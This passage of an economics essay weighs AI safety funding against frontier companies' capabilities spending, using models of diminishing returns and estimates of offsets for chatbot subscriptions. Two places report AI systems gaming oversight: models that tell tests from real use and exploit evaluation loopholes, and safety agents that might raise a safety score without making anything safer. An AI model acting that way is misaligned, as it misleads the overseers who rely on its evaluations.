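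Outside the companies, the largest funder of AI safety has long been Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which granted about $73 million for it in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million. Smaller funds, universities, individual donors and a US National Science Foundation programme brought the total to roughly $100 million a year in 2022 and 2023. Adding the $32 million for company teams gives about $130 million, compared with an estimate of $9 million for the whole field in 2017.

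Public money has since become more important. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and funds research, has a budget in the tens of millions of pounds a year. Much larger private sums may follow. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, but it did not say how much would go to each. Resilience can also cover far more than preventing a loss of control.

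Anthropic's shares could matter even more. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that 5 percent of them will go to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund", and that investors valued the company at 965 billion dollars in May 2026. At that valuation, the fund's shares would be worth about 48 billion dollars. If the fund gave 1 percent of that to AI safety each year, it would add about 480 million dollars to S. Employees who hold shares may also donate some of them. But pledges and gains in the share price add to S only when somebody spends the money on safety work, and the fund can support many other causes.

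The calculations below assume that foundations, governments and other donors give a total of 300 million dollars to AI safety in 2026. This is a working assumption rather than an estimate, and it implies that funding has grown by about 32 percent a year since 2022. If the true figure were 1 billion, funding would have grown by nearly 80 percent a year, which is possible but would be surprising without several new large donors.

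### What counts as safety work

S excludes most work on fairness, privacy, jobs and disinformation, however valuable, because the catastrophe in question is loss of control. Some of the remaining work is hard to classify.

Content filtering is mostly outside S. Companies block abusive and illegal requests because customers and governments expect it, and this does little to stop an AI system from escaping human control. Filters that refuse help with biological weapons may prevent a different kind of catastrophe. Someone who studies misuse as well as loss of control should include these filters in S and use a hazard that covers both.

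Only part of security spending belongs in S. Ordinary protection of offices and customer records is a business cost. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is partly safety work because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Spending on barriers that keep an AI system inside the computers assigned to it belongs entirely in S, even if the security department pays for them.

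Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A test counts as safety work if a bad result would lead someone to delay a release, restrict access or change the model. If nobody would act on the result, the spending doesn't reduce risk, even though it will still appear in the safety budget. Engineers also use tests, sometimes the same ones, to find weaknesses to fix so they can sell a better product.

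Interpretability researchers look inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. Their work could reveal that a system has aims its developers did not intend, so it belongs in S, but it could also help developers make better models. Excluding every project with a commercial use would leave very little in S, so it is simpler to count such work and estimate that side effect separately.

Policy work, such as research on regulation or campaigns for it, also meets the definition, but it reduces risk differently. A successful law may lower C or change how companies use their compute without adding to what safety researchers know. A model in which safety funding buys only technical knowledge should therefore leave policy work out.

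These decisions can change S substantially. If a quarter of the compute that Anthropic labelled as safety were content filtering, removing it would lower S by about $200 million a year, which is two thirds of the total assumed for all foundations and governments.

### Counting publications instead of money

Because there is so little financial data, some people have looked at what the companies publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index since 2023. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share had changed.

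The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. Finke thought this contradicted Anthropic's reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. He also suggested a more innocent explanation, that teams working on products such as Claude Code had begun to write more for the public.

Commenters on Finke's post pointed out that the program had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research. Finke agreed and said he would need to produce a second version. The uncertainty ranges for the companies also overlapped or nearly did, and a blog post at one company can take far more work than a paper at another. The fall at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of a change in its priorities.

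A deeper objection is that frontier companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Finke had expected successful results to appear after perhaps six months, but a commenter replied that this seldom happens. Counting publications can therefore greatly overstate safety's share of research. If a company has 50 safety projects and 950 capabilities projects, and publishes 40 of each, safety makes up half of its publications but only 5 percent of its research. DeepMind's count is also skewed in the other direction, because it publishes a lot of work in biology, weather and other sciences. That work lowers the safety share but isn't evidence of how DeepMind develops its main models.

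Publication counts can still show whether outsiders are getting more safety research to read. They are close to useless for estimating S/C, and I expect a company's publication policy to affect its count more than its budget does.

### What 100 million dollars amounts to

Comparing S with C for 2026 requires a rough total for all the frontier companies. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $22 billion a year by the second quarter. At the end of 2025, these two had 48 percent of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to the five leading developers. If the other three spend in proportion to their share, all five spend about $150 billion on compute. If half of that goes to research, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, research compute comes to $75 billion. If all compute makes up 60 percent of the companies' costs, their total spending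 is $250 billion.

The table combines these figures with three definitions of S. The first includes only the $300 million assumed for foundations, governments and other donors. The second adds $0.8 billion for Anthropic's safety compute. The third instead adds $4.5 billion, which is the amount if all five companies match Anthropic's 6 percent. There is no evidence that they do, so the last row is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

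| What S includes | S, in billions of dollars | 100 million more, as a percentage of S | S/C, research compute (75 billion) | S/C, all company spending (250 billion) | S/C, data-centre investment (1,000 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside funders only | 0.3 | 33% | 0.4% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Outside funders and Anthropic | 1.1 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Outside funders and all five companies | 4.8 | 2% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 0.48% |

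The same donation is a 33 percent increase in the first row and a 2 percent increase in the last. On the other side, 100 million dollars is never more than about 0.13 percent of C. The ratio S/C varies by a factor of more than 200 across the table. (The companies' safety compute also sits inside the 75 billion. Taking it out would raise the highest ratio from 6.4 to 6.8 percent, which is a small correction compared with everything else.)

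The elasticity e_S has to change with the definition of S, because a grant to a research group lowers the hazard by the same amount whether or not S includes Anthropic's compute. S is 16 times as large in the last row as in the first, so a 1 percent increase is 16 times as many dollars. If the added spending is as productive as the rest, e_S should be 16 times as large too. The break-even rate is S/C multiplied by e_C/e_S, so keeping e_S at 0.3 for every definition can change the estimated value of a safety dollar by a factor of 16 with no new evidence about AI.

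### How fast the two budgets grow

Epoch AI finds that the largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70 percent a year. Frontier developers' spending has grown faster. OpenAI spent about 7 billion dollars on compute in 2024 and 16 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend roughly three times the 2025 amount in 2026. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold in the year to mid-2026, from 1.39 billion to 5.56 billion dollars.

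Safety funding grew about fourteenfold between 2017 and 2022–23, or roughly 60 percent a year. This rate is a poor guide to the future because funding started from almost nothing and the two estimates don't cover exactly the same things. Keeping up with the growth in capabilities spending also takes much more money now. If outside funders spend $300 million, they need another $210 million next year to match growth of 70 percent, and another $600 million to match a company that triples its budget. Safety compute inside a company keeps pace with the company's total compute as long as its share stays the same.

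### Prices and quality

A dollar buys different amounts of work in safety and in capabilities, and those amounts change from year to year. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, so a fixed budget bought about 23 percent less computing time. Over longer periods, though, chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so spending totals understate how quickly the companies' computing power has grown.

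How large a donation looks also depends on whether safety research is short of people or compute. If an experienced safety researcher costs 500,000 dollars a year, including overheads, 100 million dollars pays for 200 of them. That is a large addition to a small field, though finding 200 suitable researchers is a separate problem. At 2 dollars an hour, a typical price for an H100 chip in 2024, the same money rents about 5,700 chips for a year, or a third of 1 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

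Totals also count a failed project as much as a successful one. One commenter on Finke's post believed that no AI company does any safety work that could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams. If that is right, the billions in the last row of the table buy nothing useful, and 100 million dollars given to good outside researchers is a very large increase in the safety work that matters. The opposite view is also reasonable, since company researchers can study unreleased models and change how their employer trains them, which most outsiders cannot do. On that view, the same donation is a much smaller relative increase, perhaps 2 percent.

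## Diminishing returns on the two sides

If an extra 100 million dollars increases safety funding by 9 percent, it will probably increase safety progress by less than 9 percent. Funders tend to pay for the best projects first, experienced researchers are scarce, and two teams sometimes do the same work. Capabilities research has similar problems on a much larger budget. Comparing a dollar on each side therefore requires an estimate of how quickly returns diminish on each. As before, S includes everyone's safety spending, and C excludes the cost of serving customers.

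### Power laws and logarithms

Most models use one of two curves for the progress that money buys:

power law: progress = k × S^n

logarithmic: progress = a + b × ln S

Here k, n, a and b are constants, and capabilities progress has the same form with C in place of S. Under a power law, 1 percent more funding produces about n percent more progress at any budget, and returns diminish if n is below 1. With n = 0.5 (square-root returns), four times the funding produces twice the progress. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of funding adds the same amount of progress, so going from $10 million to $20 million adds as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion.

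If both sides have square-root returns, safety funding S is $100 million and capabilities funding C is $10 billion, then safety progress is √100, or 10 units, and capabilities progress is √10,000, or 100 units (with money in millions and k set to 1). Another $1 million would add about 0.05 units (0.5 percent) to safety progress or about 0.005 units (0.005 percent) to capabilities progress. The safety gain is therefore 10 times as large in units and 100 times as large in percentage terms.

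Other curves give different ratios for the same budgets:

| Returns on both sides | Units added by a safety dollar, relative to a capabilities dollar | Percentage added, relative to a capabilities dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (n = 1) | 1 | 100 |
| Square root (n = 0.5) | 10 | 100 |
| Steeper power law (n = 0.3) | 25 | 100 |
| Logarithmic, with progress starting at the first million | 100 | 200 |

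The percentage ratio is 100 for every power law with the same exponent n on both sides, because the percentage gain is n times the percentage increase in funding and n cancels. The ratio in units is much less robust because it depends on both n and the choice of unit. Counting each unit of safety progress double, for example, turns the tenfold advantage into a twentyfold one without any change in the research.

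The effect on risk also depends on how the hazard responds to each kind of progress, which neither ratio measures. If the hazard depends on the gap between the two, measured in the same units, the figure of 10 applies, and 10 cents of safety funding offsets a dollar of capabilities funding. If it depends on their ratio, the figure of 100 applies, and 1 cent is enough. But a 1 percent gain in capabilities might raise the hazard 200 times as much as a 1 percent gain in safety lowers it, for instance because most safety work has little to do with loss of control. Offsetting a dollar of capabilities funding would then take 2 dollars of safety funding, even with square-root returns on both sides.

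### From funding to progress to hazard

The elasticities e_S and e_C combine two effects. Write q_S for the percentage by which safety progress rises when S rises by 1 percent, and h_S for the percentage by which the hazard falls when safety progress rises by 1 percent. Define q_C and h_C in the same way for capabilities, where the hazard rises. Then:

e_S = h_S × q_S

e_C = h_C × q_C

If 1 percent more funding brings 0.5 percent more safety progress, and 1 percent more progress lowers the hazard by 0.6 percent, then 1 percent more funding lowers the hazard by 0.3 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to longer chains, multiplying the elasticities along each route from cause to effect and then adding the products. A grant that pays for both experiments and the training of new researchers has two such routes.

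The break-even rate from the second section becomes:

dS/dC = (h_C/h_S) × (q_C/q_S) × (S/C)

If returns diminish equally fast on the two sides, q_C/q_S is 1 and diminishing returns don't change the break-even rate, though they still reduce the effect of a dollar of either safety or capabilities funding.

Logarithmic returns also give some support to the assumption of constant elasticities. In Gan's model, a fixed addition to safety knowledge cuts the hazard by a fixed proportion. If each doubling of S adds the same amount of knowledge, it also cuts the hazard by the same proportion, so e_S is constant. An e_S of 0.3 corresponds to a 19 percent cut per doubling. If knowledge instead grew with the square root of funding, e_S would double every time funding quadrupled.

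### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows whether making advanced AI safe would take 100 million dollars or 100 billion. Cotton-Barratt argues that this ignorance is itself a reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns. His argument, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, has four steps:

1. A problem has some difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves it completely.
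2. People don't know D even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, they should not give more than a 30 percent chance to any range from X to 10X.
3. Their beliefs about D therefore form a wide, smooth curve on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten takes up the same space.
4. Over a limited range, a wide and smooth curve is nearly flat. Any doubling within that range is then about as likely as any other to contain D.

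If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending reaches z is:

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose x is $10 million and y is $100 billion. Each factor of ten then has a 25 percent chance of containing D, and each doubling of total spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. If researchers have already spent $1 billion without success, they can rule out all lower values of D. The next doubling, to $2 billion, then has about a 15 percent chance of solving the problem. This chance is higher because the remaining range is narrower, even though the failure makes the problem as a whole look harder.

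Any one problem is solved only when spending reaches D. Logarithmic returns describe what a funder should expect beforehand if they know very little about D. Cotton-Barratt gives two cases in which the funder knows too much for the argument to work. A project may include a large, predictable task, so that spending less than the cost of that task cannot succeed. Or there may be a slow but certain method, so that D has a high chance of equaling the cost of that method. Vaccines are an example of the first case. Increasing spending from 1 to 2 million dollars cannot get a new vaccine to billions of people, even if nobody has spent anything on it before. AI safety may be similar if a solution has to include expensive tests on the largest models.

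The all-or-nothing premise is also doubtful for AI safety, which consists of many problems with partial solutions. Cotton-Barratt (2015) extends the claim to whole fields in *The law of logarithmic returns*. He assumes that the difficulties of a field's problems are spread over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others. Under these assumptions, about as many problems cost 1 to 10 million dollars to solve as cost 10 to 100 million. Solving either group yields roughly the same benefit, but the second costs ten times as much.

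This result does not require researchers to choose their projects perfectly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's calculations, researchers work on 100 equally valuable problems at once, each 5 percent harder than the one before. When total spending doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of further spending falls by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. Returns diminish more slowly with 100 problems because researchers are running out of problems and can concentrate on the few that remain. AI safety seems unlikely to run out of problems, because new systems keep raising new questions.

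The assumption about value is harder to accept. Making a chatbot less rude is easier than finding out whether a highly capable system has hidden aims, but it probably does far less to prevent a catastrophe. If the most important problems are also the hardest, early spending achieves less than a logarithmic curve suggests, and later spending achieves more.

Cotton-Barratt also expects returns to be better than logarithmic at the start of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the square root of the total number of contributors in young fields and with its logarithm in mature ones. Safety research is young enough for the square root to be a reasonable guess. But Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the number of good contributors is a weak measure of progress, and it is an even weaker measure of danger prevented.

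### How AI progress responds to research

Capabilities research has much better data on diminishing returns than safety research, though the best-known evidence comes from older technologies. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) examines Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. It divides the combined research budgets of more than 30 chip and equipment companies by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number was 18 times larger in 2014 than in 1971, while chip density kept growing by about 35 percent a year, so each researcher was contributing an eighteenth as much growth. Other ways of counting the whole industry's budgets give factors from 8 to 26, while counting only Intel's gives 347. For the United States economy as a whole, growth per researcher fell by a factor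 of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s.

This finding can mislead someone who wants a value for q_C, because Bloom and colleagues measure ideas as percentage improvements. "Harder to find" means that a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. A larger research budget can still greatly raise the level of technology. Chip density, for example, grew by 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 6.8 percent. The ratio of these growth rates suggests that a sustained 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raised density by about 5 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because chip makers also benefited from discoveries in other fields.

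Cunningham and colleagues recommend the same division for AI. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow at steady rates, the long-run return to research is:

return to research = growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research effort

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach the same performance. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of its growth, including threefold a year for initial training alone and tenfold a year including later training and other improvements. For inputs, they cite Epoch AI's estimate that frontier companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and another estimate that the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. They also cite a finding that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

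A rough calculation from these numbers gives staff a weight of one third and compute a weight of two thirds, and assumes that staff grow 2.5-fold a year. Research effort then grows by about 1.1 a year in natural logarithms. Threefold growth in efficiency is also about 1.1, so the return is close to 1. Tenfold growth would make it about 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates of efficiency progress and gets 0.92 a year, mainly for the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance. It also cites growth of 0.85 a year in OpenAI's staff. The return would be about 1.1 if staff were the only input, and about 0.8 with the combined growth of 1.1 for staff and compute.

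Short-run estimates are much lower. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation by AI affects the economy, assumes that 1 percent more spending on software research makes software progress 0.14 percent faster. This figure is the product of two elasticities, since 1 percent more money buys 0.35 percent more research labour and 1 percent more labour speeds up progress by 0.4 percent. The 0.4 comes from Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good data. The range for the combined figure in *GATE* is about 0.06 to 1, so 0.14 is only a weak central guess. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) puts the elasticity of research output with respect to labour at 0.8, twice the chess figure.

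The short-run exponent of 0.14 describes this year's pace of progress, while the long-run return of 1 describes the eventual level after a permanent increase in research effort. If the dangerous period for AI lasts only a few years, the right q_C probably lies between the two.

Growth in compute also makes it hard to attribute progress to research effort at all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the existing estimates come from years when developers were rapidly increasing their compute. Some of the progress that looks like better software may have required that compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this concern with experiments and extrapolation. It finds that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, and a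 better balance between model size and training data. Both bring much larger gains when developers have more compute, so the same discoveries would have produced less progress if compute had not grown.

This is a major difficulty for estimating what hiring researchers achieves. It matters less for comparing S with C, because C pays for both researchers and compute. But C therefore also funds larger training runs, which improve models even without new discoveries. An estimate of q_C that covers only algorithmic research leaves out that part of the effect.

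### What returns to safety spending might look like

No comparable estimate exists for safety. Chip researchers can count transistors, and AI companies can measure how much compute it takes to reach a given test score. Safety researchers can count how often a model behaves badly in a test, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If the number of failures halves, the model may therefore be safer, or it may be better at recognising tests.

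Cook and Corlouer accordingly had to guess. Their model divides safety spending between research and influence over AI developers. For research, it has the form:

yearly growth of research stock = (yearly spending)^0.3 − 3 percent of the existing stock

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling the research budget speeds up new research by about 23 percent. The 3 percent represents old work that stops being useful as AI systems change. Cook and Corlouer give a 90 percent range of 0.1 to 0.6 for the exponent, so doubling the budget could speed up research by 7 to 52 percent. They suggest that citations or readers' votes on research posts might narrow the range. Their exponent for influence is lower, at 0.2, because spending on influence ranges from paying one organiser to investing in an AI company, and these are so different that returns probably fall steeply between them.

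Cook and Corlouer model the chance that AI goes well as an S-shaped function of research and influence together. With these inputs, they find that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 percent. Actual spending at the time was at most 3 percent. The best spending schedule usually does 5 to 15 percent better than spending only investment income.

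Philip Trammell, an economist who has built similar models, thought the approach was broadly right for a funder who controls the whole safety budget, but that the model had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. His example was the "fire alarm", a short period in which funders know that artificial general intelligence is about to arrive. Cook and Corlouer gave research spending in this period an exponent of 0.05, to represent worse returns than usual. But whether a lower exponent means worse returns depends on the unit of money. Measured in millions, spending of $100 million a year gives 100^0.3, or 4.0, at normal times and 100^0.05, or 1.3, after the alarm. Measured in billions, the same spending gives 0.5 and 0.9, so spending after the alarm looks better.

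Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after the alarm, and that the reversal should not occur when money is measured in millions, as it is in the model. He planned to keep one exponent in future and multiply it by a constant for the alarm period. This is a good answer for the main results, but it does not show that the chosen size of the fall in returns is meaningful, and he had not yet worked through Trammell's other criticisms. The recommendation to spend faster may well hold despite them, but the exponent of 0.3 is a judgment and gives little independent evidence about q_S.

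Jones, whose 2025 model goes directly from safety spending to extinction risk, uses a different curve:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, x is spending and α is its effectiveness. With the baseline inputs from the first section, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Spending this much is worthwhile because US agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

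Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, and the recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers how much people should be willing to pay to avoid extinction, and also concludes that the world spends too little on AI safety. Willingness to pay measures the value of reducing risk, but it doesn't show how much the next dollar reduces it. In Jones's model, that depends on the shape of the curve.

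In the baseline, the elasticity of risk with respect to spending is 0.275 at the recommended level of spending, close to the e_S of 0.3 in earlier examples. It is far lower at today's level. If the world spends $5 billion a year on safety and produces a little over $100 trillion, Jones's curve gives an e_S of about 0.0002, so doubling safety funding would lower the risk by less than 0.02 percent. With a constant e_S of 0.3, the same doubling would lower the hazard by 19 percent.

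As with the two hazard formulas in the second section, the difference comes from the curves' shapes at small sums. Jones's curve is almost a straight line near zero, so the first billion dollars has about the same effect as the tenth. The shape near zero matters little for Jones's question, which was whether society should spend whole percentages of GDP. But a donor's decision about whether to give 1 million dollars depends on that part of the curve, which nobody has measured.

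### Small fields, scarce people and accumulated research

Returns may also increase before they diminish. The first researchers can make later work easier by writing textbooks, building testing tools and training others. Cook and Corlouer's model has an exponent for this effect, but they set it to zero because they could not tell whether new researchers gain more from earlier work than they lose by having to learn it. Their S-shaped success curve also gives increasing returns at first, so a small funder may do best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

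If returns are increasing, a large grant achieves more per dollar than a small one, and past results underestimate what further money can do. Increasing returns are most plausible for shared tools and training. They are less plausible for a field that already spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, although a topic within it may still have only a handful of researchers.

Shortages have the opposite effect. If 1 percent more money buys only 0.35 percent more research labour, as *GATE* assumes for software research, doubling a budget buys about 27 percent more labour. With the chess exponent of 0.4, that speeds up progress by only 10 percent. The rest of the money goes into higher salaries, less productive hires and other costs. Safety research might do even worse, because good research directions are scarce as well as good researchers. One commenter on Cook and Corlouer's model doubted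 that there was an endless supply of projects of slowly falling quality, and suggested that funders might already be paying for every project they considered worthwhile. If so, more money achieves little until somebody finds new projects. Grantmakers can spend some of the money on finding them, but this takes time.

Time also matters because S and C are yearly flows, while researchers build on everything that earlier spending produced. Suppose safety spending has been constant for 10 years, with an exponent of 0.3 and no loss of old research. Doubling the budget for a single year adds only 2.3 percent to the total stock of research. Keeping it doubled for the next 10 years makes the stock 11.5 percent larger than it would otherwise be.

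The difference between flow and stock also affects the comparison with capabilities. If both sides have square-root returns, C triples every year and S grows by 30 percent a year, the latest year's work accounts for about 42 percent of all capabilities progress but only 12 percent of all safety progress. The same percentage increase in one year's funding therefore moves the capabilities stock more, relative to its size, than the safety stock. In the example with C = 100·S, the safety dollar's hundredfold percentage advantage shrinks to about thirtyfold, which is still large, but treating yearly budgets as stocks overstates the advantage by a factor of more than three.

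### Can money buy automated safety researchers?

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes safety experiments, runs them and interprets the results with little human help. If such agents work well, funders no longer have to wait for scarce researchers. Twice the compute budget pays for about twice as many agents, so the elasticity of research labour with respect to funding might rise from 0.35 to nearly 1. With the same exponent of 0.4 for labour, doubling the budget would then speed up progress by 32 percent instead of 10 percent.

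How close safety research can get to this depends on what else the agents need. The possible bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues list include compute for experiments and human judgment about which questions are worth asking. If every agent needs an expensive experiment to test its ideas, most of the extra money goes to experiments. If a human expert has to check every result, the number of experts still limits progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also raises the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one exceptional one, which is a particular concern in a field short of good directions.

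Agents are also likely to help most where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains for tasks such as making a model cheaper to run. Some safety work can be checked this way, such as training a monitor to detect known kinds of bad behaviour, but a computer can't check whether a highly capable model would behave well outside every test. An agent working to improve a safety score may raise it without making anything safer, which would look like excellent returns to the funder.

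AI companies can buy the same kind of labour for capabilities research. If automation raises q_S and q_C by the same factor, the break-even rate does not change, although each dollar has a larger effect on both sides. Automation favours safety if a shortage of people was holding back safety research more than capabilities research, and it favours capabilities if capabilities results are easier to check than safety results. Suppose q_S and q_C both start at 0.14, and automation raises q_C to 0.4 but q_S only to 0.2. The break-even rate then doubles, so it takes twice as much safety funding to offset each dollar of capabilities funding, even though each safety dollar buys more research.

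## What one more dollar does: offsetting an AI subscription

Many people pay 20 dollars a month, or 240 dollars a year, for a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), and some of them worry that the money helps the company build dangerous systems. Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, estimates that they could cancel this effect by giving AI safety charities 87 cents for every dollar of the fee. Whether it is right to do harm and then pay to cancel it is a separate moral question.

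In this section, S is spending by foundations, governments and other donors outside the AI companies, unless stated otherwise. C is everything the frontier companies spend.

### The model

Dickens's calculation comes down to one formula:

donation per dollar of fee = V × E × K / C

V is the company valuation that a dollar of revenue adds, and E is the extra spending that follows from a dollar of valuation. K is the safety spending that would cancel all the harm AI companies do. He estimates the inputs as follows:

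1. Investors valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue in September 2025, while a typical startup was worth about 7 times revenue. Dickens takes 7 as his middle value for V, because he attributes the rest of Anthropic's multiple to hopes for future products.
2. Companies raise new capital equal to 5 to 20 percent of their valuation. With V at 7 and E at 12.5 percent, a dollar of revenue leads to about 88 cents of extra spending.
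3. C is 66 billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI raised roughly 63 billion in 2025, and Dickens assumes that they account for half of AI spending and that the money lasts 18 months. (These assumptions actually give 84 billion, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.)
4. The safety community spends 30 to 100 million dollars a year, and 10 to 100 times as much would fully offset the harm. K is therefore between 300 million and 10 billion.

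Using the middle of each range gives a K of about 3.6 billion and a donation of a little under 5 cents per dollar. Dickens entered the inputs as probability distributions in Squiggle, a programming language for uncertain quantities, and got a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents.

The mean is so much higher than the median because the formula multiplies several uncertain numbers. Results can't fall below zero but can reach many dollars when several inputs are high at once. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the usual approximation for such a product, the highest 10 percent contribute about 85 percent of the mean, and the highest 1 percent contribute about half. The least favourable numbers in Dickens's text (36, 20 percent and 10 billion) give a donation of only 1.09 dollars, and with a median of 6 cents, the mean can reach 87 cents only if some results are well above 1.09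 dollars.

The mean is also too high for a subscriber who wants the gift's expected benefit to cancel the fee's expected harm. Suppose each dollar of the fee adds a dollar to company spending, and K is equally likely to be 300 million or 10 billion. The subscriber needs to give about 0.5 cents per dollar of the fee in the first case and 15 cents in the second, for a mean of 8 cents. But each safety dollar does 33 times as much good in the first case, so 0.9 cents is enough to cancel the expected harm.

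### Other proposed offsets

Under the equal-percentage rule, with C at 66 billion dollars and S at 100 million, the offset for a subscription of 240 dollars a year is 36 cents a year. This calculation counts the fee as company spending and ignores any effect on investors.

The commenter who suggested that rule thought 10 dollars a year to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports early-career and independent safety researchers, would more than suffice. In the 2024 discussion *Boycott OpenAI*, another commenter said an offset would cost less than 1 dollar a month, and said he was not giving his reasons.

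In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish (2023) chose a much larger amount. To offset two years of payments to OpenAI, he donated as much as he had paid in fees, giving 240 dollars each to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had no principled reason for this one-to-one ratio, except that it is an obvious one for people to settle on.

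| Basis | Yearly donation for a 240-dollar subscription |
|---|---|
| Equal percentages | $0.36 |
| The commenter who suggested equal percentages | $10 |
| Commenter in *Boycott OpenAI* | less than $12 |
| Dickens, median | $14 |
| Dickens, mean | $209 |
| Ladish | $240 |

The largest of these is more than 600 times the smallest. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, $1 million pays for roughly 10 years of one person's work through the Long-Term Future Fund. At that price, $240 buys about five hours of work and 36 cents buys about 26 seconds.

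K accounts for most of the gap between Dickens and the equal-percentage rule. If K is m times current safety spending, his donation is V × E × m × S/C. The break-even rate in the second section has the same form, with e_C/e_S in place of m, so Dickens treats a percentage change in company spending as 10 to 100 times as important as the same percentage change in safety funding. He calls K the hardest number to estimate and doesn't claim much evidence for his range.

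As with the break-even rate, the overall level of danger largely cancels out of the comparison. A commenter on Ladish's post argued that even one subscriber among millions can do serious harm, because a catastrophe would be so bad. The safety researcher Neel Nanda replied that a worse catastrophe also makes work to prevent it more valuable. This doesn't mean the harm is too small to care about.

### Current inputs

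The third section's estimates were 250 billion dollars for C and, as a working assumption, 300 million for S. With these figures and the middle values for the other inputs, K is 16.5 billion and the donation is 5.8 cents per dollar, or 14 dollars a year. This is close to the earlier result because S and C are both roughly four times their earlier values. The equal-percentage offset falls slightly, to 29 cents a year.

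V may need updating too. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's revenue was approaching 45 billion dollars a year in May 2026. Its valuation that month was 965 billion dollars, about 21 times its revenue. Using 21 instead of 7 triples the donation to 17 cents per dollar, but it assumes that one more dollar of revenue adds as much value as the average dollar does.

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from 5.8 cents.

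| Input | Range | Donation per dollar of fee |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation per dollar of revenue (V) | 1 to 36 | 0.8 to 30 cents |
| Spending per dollar of valuation (E) | 5 to 20% | 2.3 to 9.2 cents |
| Company spending (C) | 500 down to 125 billion | 2.9 to 12 cents |
| Cost of a full offset (K) | 0.3 to 30 billion | 0.1 to 10.5 cents |

K affects the answer most, changing it by a factor of 100, and even that range may be too narrow. Defining K as a multiple of current safety spending is also odd, because if donors doubled S tomorrow, K would double too, although the problem would be no harder. Keeping K at the original 3.6 billion lowers the donation to 1.3 cents. Counting the companies' own safety work in S, at the upper estimate of 4.8 billion, and still multiplying by 55 raises it to 92 cents.

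### Average and marginal dollars

Dickens divides the cost of cancelling all the harm by all company spending. This gives the average effect of a dollar on each side, but a subscriber needs the marginal effect. He acknowledges that a donation may do more or less than the average safety dollar. But his average covers every dollar up to a safety budget 10 to 100 times larger than today's, including many that would go to much weaker projects.

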